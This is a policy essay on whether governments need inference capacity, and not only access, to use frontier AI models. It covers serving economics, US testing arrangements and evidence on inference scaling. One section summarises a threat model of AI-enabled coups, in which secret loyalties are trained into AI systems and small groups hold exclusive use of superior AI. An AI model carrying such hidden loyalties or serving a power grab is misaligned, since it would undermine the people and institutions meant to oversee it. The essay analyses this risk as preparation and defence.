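# Inference compute as a limit on government use of frontier AI

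## Why governments would want guaranteed use of companies' internal models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build them, and their staff use each new model for weeks or months before most outsiders can. Some writers on AI policy want governments to be able to use the same models, so that company insiders are not the only people with these capabilities. One objection is that permission to use a model does little for a government that cannot also run it at a scale comparable to the companies' own. Whether this objection holds depends partly on how AI models work and on what governments already receive.

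### What it takes to run a model

Developers train a model by running a program that processes an enormous amount of text, code and other data and gradually adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. The model receives a user's request as a string of tokens, which are small units of text or code often shorter than a word, and it produces its answer in tokens too, usually one at a time. Each new token requires another round of arithmetic with the weights.

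That arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs that are specialised for AI workloads. A given set of accelerators can produce only so many tokens per second. Inference compute is the processing power used for this work, and users run short of it when the chips are busy. Because a model's weights are easy to copy, a company with enough accelerators can run thousands of copies at once, while a user with the same model but few accelerators can run only a few copies, or slow ones.

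Agents use more inference compute than ordinary chats. An agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. An agent asked to fix a large piece of software reads files, writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again, perhaps for hours, consuming tokens at every step. A company can run many agents at once, and some of them do the company's own AI research and engineering. For that work, the company will often use an internal model, which is one it uses itself but has not released, or has released only to a few outsiders.

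### The worry about exclusive access

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why it might matter who can command such agents. It describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power over a country. The report argues that rulers have always needed people such as soldiers and civil servants, some of whom will refuse an illegal order, and that AI systems able to do the same work would remove the need for their consent.

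The paper describes several ways this could go wrong. Leaders could staff an army or a government with AI systems loyal to them alone. Somebody inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The last danger concerns access most directly, and it could arise even if no army or ministry had adopted AI.

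Several companies now compete and each has thousands of employees, but Forethought argues that sole use is still possible because both the number of companies and the number of employees with access could fall. Training costs are rising steeply, which reduces how many companies can compete. The first company to build AI that speeds up AI research could move well ahead of the rest, and a government might merge the remaining projects on security grounds. Within each company, many employees used the newest models in April 2025, when the report appeared, because their research depended on it. Once AI does the research, the company has less need to give those employees access, and as the models become more dangerous, it has a reason to withhold access. Chief executives could exempt themselves from such restrictions by citing productivity or legal liability. They could also direct more computing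 power to their own projects, which would raise their capabilities further.

The argument depends heavily on how many AI systems a company could run. The authors estimate that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system around the clock. The top of that range depends on the strong assumption that the systems will need no more computation than a human brain does. If they need a thousand times more, the company could run a million copies instead of a billion, which would still be a very large workforce. The argument concerns AI well beyond anything that existed when they wrote, and it is based on incentives and opportunity, since nobody has yet attempted a coup of this kind. It gives a reason to prepare but little indication of how likely such a coup is.

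Their remedy, among others, is to share capabilities with several independent parties. Where a capability is safe to release, the public should have it. Where it is not, the authors want trusted outsiders to have it, such as auditors, national AI safety institutes and representatives of both the executive and the legislature, with several parties monitoring the use. They vary the recipients by capability:

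- Skill at strategy should spread widely, to representatives of all political parties if not to the public.
- Hacking skill should go first to the people who secure critical systems.
- Skill at AI research should go to employees and auditors, who could otherwise not detect a hidden loyalty.
- Military capabilities should stay in few hands, but under the oversight of more than one government body.

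A guarantee to one government is narrower than the sharing the paper recommends. The paper counts heads of state among the likeliest coup leaders, so by its reasoning, giving a president exclusive use would only move the danger. Its advice on sharing also specifies who should have access to which capabilities, but not how much they should be able to use. Giving an auditor one slow copy of a model would satisfy it, as would giving the auditor ten thousand fast ones. The paper does ask companies to disclose how much compute goes to which uses, so it evidently treats the amount as something outsiders should know.

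### Undisclosed models

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, makes a similar demand for a different reason. It worries less about executives seizing power than about foreign spies, or careless or disloyal employees, getting hold of capabilities that the US government does not know about. The institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) calls such capabilities "undisclosed models", meaning models that a company has just finished training and that only its staff know about and use.

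The institute estimates that in early 2026 these models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The gap arises because engineers normally need weeks after training to make a model refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure to serve it cheaply enough, and improve its performance on important tasks. The delay can be longer, as with OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced in December 2024 and released four months later. In the meantime, staff use the new model, largely for AI research and engineering. The institute cites Anthropic's report that its staff wrote eight times as much production code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as the average before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80% of it.

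A two-month gap matters little for most purposes, but it never closes, because by the time outsiders get one model the company is using the next. The America First Policy Institute adds that the gap is probably widening, because companies now give selected partners their strongest models before releasing them to the public. The institute also says the government cannot see what is being developed at companies that release nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, the firm started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

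The institute offers three options. The government could interpret its existing voluntary testing scheme as covering undisclosed models; the president could require leading companies to give agencies access as soon as a model matches or beats the company's best other model; or companies could report regularly on what their undisclosed models can do. Only the reporting option covers quantity, since the reports could include how much computing power a company devotes to its undisclosed models. Under the access requirement, agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the models to find and repair weaknesses in American networks. That is a large and continuing job, but the institute doesn't specify how much use of the models it would involve.

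### What the US government receives now

Two arrangements let the US government see frontier models early. The older one runs through a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); on 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

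The office has agreements with five companies. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the office has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the three newer agreements, describes evaluation of models before and after release, along with "targeted research". By then the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model can do. The testing may take place in classified settings with evaluators from other agencies.

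This is quite deep access for its purpose, which is measurement. The announcement gives no figure for how many tokens, hours or accelerators the government may use, and it does not mention agencies using the models for their own work. The agreements might contain such terms, but nothing in the public description suggests that they do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* likewise describes the office's current mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security.

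The office is not in a position to become a large user either. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The Associated Press also reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some of the people its reporters consulted fear that the centre's findings will become less independent, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money.

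The newer arrangement is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs agencies to develop classified tests for hacking ability. The director of the NSA uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. They may also ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

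The only number in the access clause is a time limit of thirty days, counted back from a model's planned release. The America First Policy Institute complains that this leaves a gap, because a model that a company intends to keep for itself has no release date. The provision on models under development might cover such a model, but the order leaves open whether that provision involves any government access or testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which explains the order to members of Congress, adds a more basic gap, that major developers may decline to take part.

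A separate provision of the order does concern use. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order depends on existing appropriations and creates no legally enforceable right. Three days after the order, Trump also issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. In the passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes, he told the national security agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that the leading models become "broadly available to national security professionals". This is much closer to what advocates of guaranteed use want, but it is an instruction to agencies and does not require companies to supply anything. "Broadly available" also describes how many people may use a model, not how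 much work they can do with it.

Officials had 60 days to turn the order's access clause into a detailed framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that they finished in August, but the White House had still not released the framework by 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. It could therefore, in principle, guarantee the government a quantity of use without outsiders knowing. The few leaked details concern review. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, says the government examines new models in secure environments while company employees face limits on using them for 30 days. If this second-hand account is accurate, the framework would briefly narrow the insiders' head start by restricting the company's use rather than expanding the government's.

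Critics doubt that any of this is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points to the export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on two Anthropic models in June, and to OpenAI's decision two weeks later to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The criticism may well be right, and these cases show that the government has considerable power over when a model reaches the public. But the power to delay a release does not provide any output to an agency that wants to use the model.

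### The argument about scale

The government's current arrangements are suited to finding out what a model can do. A modest amount of inference may be enough for that, and it addresses much of the concern about secrecy in both reports. Acting as a counterweight to company insiders is more demanding. If the danger is that insiders can set an enormous number of agents to work on hacking, strategy or AI research, then a government that hopes to check them must be able to do comparable work itself, or at least enough to defend against theirs. The argument that model access (permission and a technical route to use a model) is not enough for this has three premises and a conclusion.

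1. Much of a frontier model's value comes from running it at scale, with many agents at once or with long runs on hard problems. If one copy that answers once did nearly as well, a small allowance would be enough.
2. The companies run their models at scale internally. If most of their computers are busy with training or with customers, the insiders' advantage is smaller than the total stock of chips suggests.
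3. Governments cannot do the same. This could be true for want of accelerators, but also for want of money, security clearances or staff, and more computers would cure only the first of these.
4. Therefore access without capacity, the amount of inference that a user can run in a given time, is a weak counterweight to people who have both.

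## The difference between model access, capacity and priority

Model access can be a login or a copy of the weights. Capacity can be measured in tokens per second or in the number of agents running at once. Priority is a user's place in the queue, which matters only when demand exceeds capacity.

An agency can have access, capacity or priority without the other two. An evaluator whose account allows a few requests a minute has access but almost no capacity. A laboratory with many idle accelerators has capacity, but it can run only the models whose weights it holds. An agency could also have priority with little capacity, if its contract puts its requests ahead of every other customer's but allows very few of them, or priority without access to internal models, if the contract covers only released ones.

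AI companies already sell access, capacity and priority separately. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest numbered tier allowed 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. OpenAI offered priority processing as a separate level of service. Amazon and Google sold reserved capacity as "provisioned throughput". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty ways of governing AI models while they run, and lists access control and rate limiting as separate mechanisms.

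### How one model serves many users

Accelerator chips process a request's whole input together before they generate the first token of the answer. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why a chip generating an answer to a single request uses only 5–10% of its arithmetic power. For every new token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from its memory, which takes far longer than the arithmetic that follows. The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip fetches the weights once and uses them to produce the next token for many requests together. Large batches can raise the share of arithmetic power used to 80–90%.

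Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts:

time per token = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the bytes per second that the chip can read from memory, b the number of requests in the batch, and C the arithmetic operations per second that the chip can perform. The time spent reading weights, p × N ÷ B, stays the same however many users share the batch. The arithmetic time, 2 × N × b ÷ C, grows with every user. As long as reading takes longer than the arithmetic, adding users slows no one down, and total output rises in proportion to their number. Once the arithmetic takes longer, each added user slows all the others and total output stays flat.

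The A100, an older NVIDIA accelerator, can give a single user about 145 tokens per second when running a small model of 7 billion weights, based on Lian and colleagues' figures. It could serve about 150 users at that speed by Erdil's formula, for a total of about 22,000 tokens per second. Real systems fall short of this. *SLIM* (2026) measured four small open models and found that output levelled off well before the chip's memory was full, while waiting times kept rising.

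Memory is another limit. For each request, the chip stores its intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, so that it does not have to process that text again for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text, so long texts force smaller batches, as *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) explains. The largest models also need several chips just to hold their weights. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) describes the ways of dividing a model between chips, all of which add time for passing data between them.

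Users of such a system normally share chips, and their requests are processed in batches with other people's. When there are more requests than the batches can hold, the operator can make some wait, refuse them, or enlarge the batches, which slows everyone down. Rate limits keep this from happening too often. All four vendors that Ansari examined set quotas for each customer and return an error when a customer exceeds them. Ansari points out that a vendor can change how much inference a customer can run by changing the quota, without adding hardware. A company could therefore multiply an agency's capacity in an afternoon and withdraw it just as fast. A rate limit is only a maximum, so it doesn't guarantee that chips will be free when the customer's request arrives.

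### Counting agents

In each step of batched generation, every request receives one new token. Total output is therefore the batch size divided by the time between tokens, as *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) sets out. Turning that around gives the number of agents that a system can support:

agents running at once = tokens per second available ÷ tokens per second each agent uses

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's accelerators can produce 1,000,000 output tokens per second with a certain model, and that each agent uses 50 per second. The company can then run 20,000 agents at once. A government with a quota of 1% of this capacity has 10,000 tokens per second, which supports 200 agents of the same quality.

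Current hardware can easily generate a million tokens per second. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* describes an industry benchmark in which 288 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They generated about 1.6 million tokens per second when they had to answer requests promptly as they arrived, and about 2.5 million when they could process a batch of requests in any order.

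The formula works only if both of its inputs count the same tokens, which is easy to get wrong because agents read far more than they write. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) present a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, starting from 393 recorded by staff at their research firm, SemiAnalysis. According to vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used serving program, the benchmark's median session has 43 turns, and the median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. More than 96% of the input repeats earlier text that is still in the cache, so it takes little compute to process, but some measures of throughput include it, such as the one in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which describes a rival benchmark. For a request of that median size, input and output together come to about 320 times the output alone. A guarantee of 10,000 tokens per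 second could therefore support 200 agents if it counts only output, but less than one if it also counts input.

The 50 tokens per second must also be an average over the agent's whole running time. Agents stop generating while they wait for a program to run or a page to load. An agent that generates at 50 tokens per second but spends half its time waiting averages 25. The same supply can then support up to twice as many agents, if memory can hold their caches.

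### Model size, long context and quick replies

Both expressions in Erdil's formula grow with the number of weights, so a model twice as large yields about half as many tokens from the same chips. Many leading models reduce the computation by using only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has about 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion at a time, according to Quilici and colleagues. But all the weights still have to be in memory, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion, does not fit on a single server of NVIDIA's B200 chips. Internal models may be even harder to serve, because engineers may not have finished making them efficient. A quota set as a number of chips would then support fewer agents on the newest model than on the one before it.

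Long context, meaning a long text that the model must take into account, reduces output because it adds arithmetic. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) approximates the arithmetic for each token as 2 × N plus an amount proportional to the length of the context. Long context also reduces output by filling memory. Quilici and colleagues compared two NVIDIA servers running DeepSeek V4 Pro. The B300 server, whose chips have 50% more memory than the B200's, could keep about 43 million tokens of context in its fastest memory and handled 384 sessions at once with little strain. The B200 server could keep 22 million, and with 196 sessions it was already retrieving nearly a fifth of the context from slower memory.

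Requiring quick replies reduces output further, especially when contexts are long. Lian and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, on eight H20 chips and varied how quickly the system had to begin each reply. The table gives total output in tokens per second.

| Context length (tokens) | No time limit | Strictest time limit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6,400 | 5,440 | 15% |
| 32,000 | 5,820 | 3,490 | 40% |
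| 64,000 | 5,130 | 2,050 | 60% |

The strictest limit is an extreme case. With a setting typical of commercial services, output at 64,000 tokens fell only to 4,260. The experiment also covers only one model on one machine, under a load designed to expose the loss. But the same reasoning applies to government use. Nobody is waiting for the first word from an agent that works overnight, so an agency can accept slower replies from it and get more work from the same chips.

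Speed during the reply matters even more. In a SemiAnalysis test published in *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The system could then serve only about one three-hundredth as many users, because it produced a thirtieth as many tokens and each user received them ten times as fast. A cluster that supported 20,000 agents at the lower speed would support about 65 at the higher one, compared with roughly 1,900 if its total output stayed the same.

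Simple division is more accurate at modest speeds. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that GB300 chips supported 91,507 agents per megawatt of electricity at 20 tokens per second each in the benchmark run by Artificial Analysis. NVIDIA gives 61,400 at 30 tokens per second. Both figures imply a total of about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt. The comparison is rough, because NVIDIA's speed levels do not match the 20, 60 and 180 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis announced. But it suggests that the formula is reliable for small changes in speed, while large changes require a new measurement of the available output.

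### Four agencies

An agency might have a login but a low rate limit, such as the 30,000 input tokens a minute of Anthropic's lowest paid tier. If repeated text counts towards the limit, one median request from a coding agent would use almost five minutes' allowance. If only new text counts, the agency could make about five such requests a minute once a session was under way, which might keep one agent busy. The agency has access and can learn a good deal about the model, but higher priority in the queue wouldn't help it, because it would reach its own quota long before the company's chips were fully used.

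An agency that holds the model's weights but few suitable accelerators has the most secure form of access, since no company can cut it off, and it has no outside customers to compete with. Its capacity is limited by its hardware, and the type of chip matters as much as the number. NVIDIA reports that, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 30 tokens per second per agent, one GB300 supports 57.5 agents and one H200, from an earlier generation, supports 1.4. At those rates, 20,000 agents would need about 350 GB300s or 14,300 H200s. NVIDIA has an interest in selling the newer chip, but Quilici and colleagues also found that the H200 lacks the memory to serve the DeepSeek model to many users at once. An agency that bought thousands of accelerators a few years ago could still be short of capacity for a current model.

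An agency with ample accelerators but only last year's model is in the opposite position. It might run more agents than the company does, and it decides which of its jobs run first, but it has no access to the frontier model. Counting its tokens can overstate its position, because a token from a weaker model may be worth less. More chips would help only to the extent that many copies of the older model can do the work of fewer copies of the new one.

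The last agency has a large quota that the company suspends whenever it is busy. Suppose the quota supports 4,000 agents and the company suspends it for eight hours a day. The agency would average about 2,700 agents, which would look generous in an annual report and may well be generous for routine work, such as searching old government software for flaws. During a widespread cyberattack, however, the company's other customers would probably want more inference too, and the agency's capacity could fall to zero just when the agency needed it. Interruptions also waste work. Ansari notes that OpenAI's standard cache keeps text for 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, and for an hour at most. After a longer suspension, each agent would have to process its whole context again before continuing.

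### Which limit is binding

The four agencies need different remedies because different limits hold them back. A binding constraint is the only limit whose loosening would increase use. An agency whose quota supports 200 agents, whose budget pays for 150, and whose cleared staff can supervise 40 will run 40. Doubling the quota would not change that. Hiring enough people to supervise 300 would raise the number to 150, and money would then be the binding constraint. Erdil's formula for a single chip has the same structure, since faster arithmetic yields no extra tokens while the chip is waiting for data from memory.

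The main limit on AI use can differ between agencies in the same government. A testing office as small as the Commerce Department's may run out of money or staff before it reaches its quota, while a large intelligence agency may have enough of both but no access to the newest model on its classified network. The limit can also differ between tasks within one agency. Scanning code overnight needs many tokens but is not urgent, so spare capacity at quiet hours would be enough, whereas responding to an intrusion needs priority at unpredictable times. The limit also changes from month to month. Access is the limit while a company keeps a model to itself, capacity may be the limit in the weeks after release as customers rush to try it, and money may be the limit at the end of the fiscal year. A shortage of computers at one agency is therefore weak evidence of a shortage at another, and guaranteed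 capacity increases an agency's use only where and when capacity is the limit.

### What existing legal thresholds count

Governments that wanted to write capacity into law would find few precedents. Ansari compared three instruments that set thresholds by computing power and found that all of them attach duties to training rather than inference. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Britain's emerging, non-statutory code of practice uses comparable benchmarks. The comparison does not cover US state laws. Ansari adds that the EU act covers models that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but that its duties on inference are undeveloped.

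A training threshold applies to a total amount of compute that is fixed once training ends, whereas inference compute is a rate that rises and falls for as long as the model is in use. Two companies with equally large models may run very different numbers of copies. A law on capacity would need to state a rate, which tokens count toward it, the model and the minimum speed. Most of this can already be measured. Ansari found that the vendors record tokens for every request, counting cached text and the model's hidden reasoning separately. But those records cover only what companies sell to customers. A guarantee defined as a share of a company's own use would require equally good records of its internal work.

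## Whether more inference compute buys more capability

The first premise of the argument about scale is that a frontier model is worth much more to a user who can run a lot of it. An agency with spare capacity can let one agent work on a problem for longer, run the agent many times and keep the best result, or have many agents divide the work. Researchers have tried all three, but the evidence on longer runs is much better than the evidence on dividing the work.

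### Longer runs

A model with enough tokens to reason can write out intermediate steps, find mistakes and try another approach before it answers. Testers can measure the benefit by running the same model on the same tasks with increasingly high token limits.

In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, with results from the security firm Irregular. It describes hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. Recent models benefited from 10 to 50 times the tokens that such tests usually allow, and about 8% of AISI's tasks needed more than 10 million. Older models gained less from the higher limit.

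In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the same effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, probably because longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI recorded the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. A task that would take a person ten times as long typically needed five to ten times as many tokens. One test, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

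A user who cuts agents off early will therefore get much less out of a model than it can do. But a long run can use many tokens without using them quickly. Even at the 30,000 input tokens a minute of Anthropic's lowest paid tier, an agent would get through 50 million in about 28 hours. An agency with one hard problem needs little capacity if it can wait a day or so. It needs more when it has hundreds of such problems or can't wait.

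The benefit of longer runs also depends on the kind of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, with token limits well above the usual ones. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
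| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks seem to gain little from more tokens, mainly because the usual token limits were already generous. AISI reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores, however, barely rose with 600 times as many tokens. Results also vary widely between models, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems.

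Newer models generally gain more from extra tokens. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest of five models stopped making progress early, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability, while three of the others were still improving at 100 million tokens. Capacity is therefore more useful to a user who also has access to the newest model.

### Repeated attempts

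Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same agent may fail at a problem on Monday and solve it on Tuesday. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of success, fifty give 92% and a hundred give more than 99%. Because the attempts can run in parallel, a user with capacity for fifty agents can have a 92% chance of success in the time a user with one agent takes to make a single attempt with a 5% chance.

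The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It also assumes that the user can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one, because fifty answers with only one correct are of little use to someone who can't identify it.

Mathematics offers a test with near-perfect checking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, worked with the mathematician Thomas Bloom to choose 68 questions associated with Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Each of five models had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two. The other four, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1,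 solved none in 272 attempts.

Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. Astra solved five of the 68 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Two of the three newly solved problems were each solved in only one of three attempts, so a user who could afford only one attempt would probably have missed them. The cost of a solution also varied considerably by chance. Astra disproved conjecture 74 in all six attempts, at costs ranging from $47 to $271.

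Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at problems 74 and 126, but all 172 of its attempts at 56 other problems failed. Overall, about 7% of its attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same 7% chance, Astra would have solved about a dozen problems instead of five. Evidently it could solve some of the problems but not most of them, at least at these budgets.

This is the main way the formula misleads when someone applies it to an average. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance per attempt on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. Its average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that fifty attempts at each problem will solve 92% of the set, but they will solve only about half. An agency with an older model therefore can't always compensate by making more attempts, because no number of attempts will solve a problem when p is zero.

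Budgets, agent set-ups and numbers of tries all varied in the extra attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), so they were not a controlled experiment. Having to write proofs in Lean also adds work, and a model might find a correct argument but fail to formalise it. Some of the unsolved problems were soon solved. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Companies seldom disclose how many attempts or how much compute such results took, so outsiders cannot tell how much of OpenAI's progress came from a better model rather than more compute.

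A user with a fixed number of tokens can make one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting the ten as a success if any one was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs raised the average success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, they raised it from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with the short runs. Agents need long runs to make progress on mathematics and software problems, so repeated attempts at them take a lot of compute.

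### Many agents on one problem

Some jobs divide easily. A hundred agents can search a hundred programs for flaws without communicating, and they will finish in roughly a hundredth of the time one agent would take. Research is harder to divide because each step depends on earlier results, and agents that do not share their findings will repeat one another's work.

Anthropic tried this in an experiment that it published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Here both models were small, and the task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. The score was the performance gap recovered:

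gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches the best accuracy.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, thought up methods, trained models and analysed the results, each on a separate virtual computer. They shared their findings on a forum and their code in a common store. They reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

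When the researchers gave each agent its own starting direction, the group improved faster and scored higher than nine agents without directions. The undirected agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own predictions. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to produce the same ideas, so adding copies adds less variety than adding people would.

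The comparison with the human researchers favors the agents, because the humans refined known methods while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited solutions for scoring. Wen and colleagues also did not report what a single agent could do in 800 hours, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of nine agents from the benefit of more hours. It is good evidence that agents using a large amount of inference can make rapid progress on a research problem with a clear score, but weaker evidence about how progress grows with the number of agents.

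The agents' methods also did not transfer reliably. The best one worked on mathematics and coding data that the agents had not used, but another worked only on the mathematics. The researchers tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, but a user who had paid for the agents would still have gained little by that stage.

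### Diminishing returns

In AISI's hacking tests, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points for 25 times the tokens, or a little over 5 points per doubling. Gaining another 25 points would take 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion per attempt, if the trend continued that far.

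On a curve of this shape, the performance gap between two users of the same model depends on the ratio of their token budgets. In AISI's example, an agency that uses a tenth as many tokens per problem as the company is about 18 points behind, whether the company uses 20 million or 200 million. That handicap is real but much smaller than a tenfold difference suggests. The company's larger advantage is the number of problems it can take on, which grows in direct proportion to its capacity.

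The Erdős attempts follow the same pattern. The first $20,000 bought two solutions, at about $10,000 each. A further $200,000 bought three more, at about $67,000 each, although some of that money went toward solving the first two again.

Eventually an agent may waste the extra tokens. Irregular measures the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls at first as the budget grows, because very short runs almost never succeed, and later rises again. By then, many of the agents still running have made a fatal mistake or are pursuing an approach that won't work, and the user would do better to start again or stop. The turning point differs between tasks and moves as models improve. AISI's longest tests allow up to 100 million tokens, and AISI found that performance would probably still have improved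 beyond that limit.

### Answers that are hard to check

Code can be checked by running tests, and a proof in Lean by compiling it, but most government work has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much such a check helps by letting models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 when they were told only that it had been saved.

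Even the 9 points depend on counting a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. A user without an answer key would have to take the first answer, take the last, or guess. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered success rates on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on the medical conversations, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A second model can sometimes choose the answer, and a small pilot suggested that this recovers much of the loss on some benchmarks.

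Taking a majority vote among many attempts is another substitute, but it fails if the attempts share a mistake, which seems to be common. Even after being told that their answers were wrong, models often submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, which ended the test. Unsuccessful runs ended this way 86% of the time on FrontierMath and 99% of the time on SWE-Bench Pro. Agreement among twenty agents may therefore provide little more evidence than one agent's answer.

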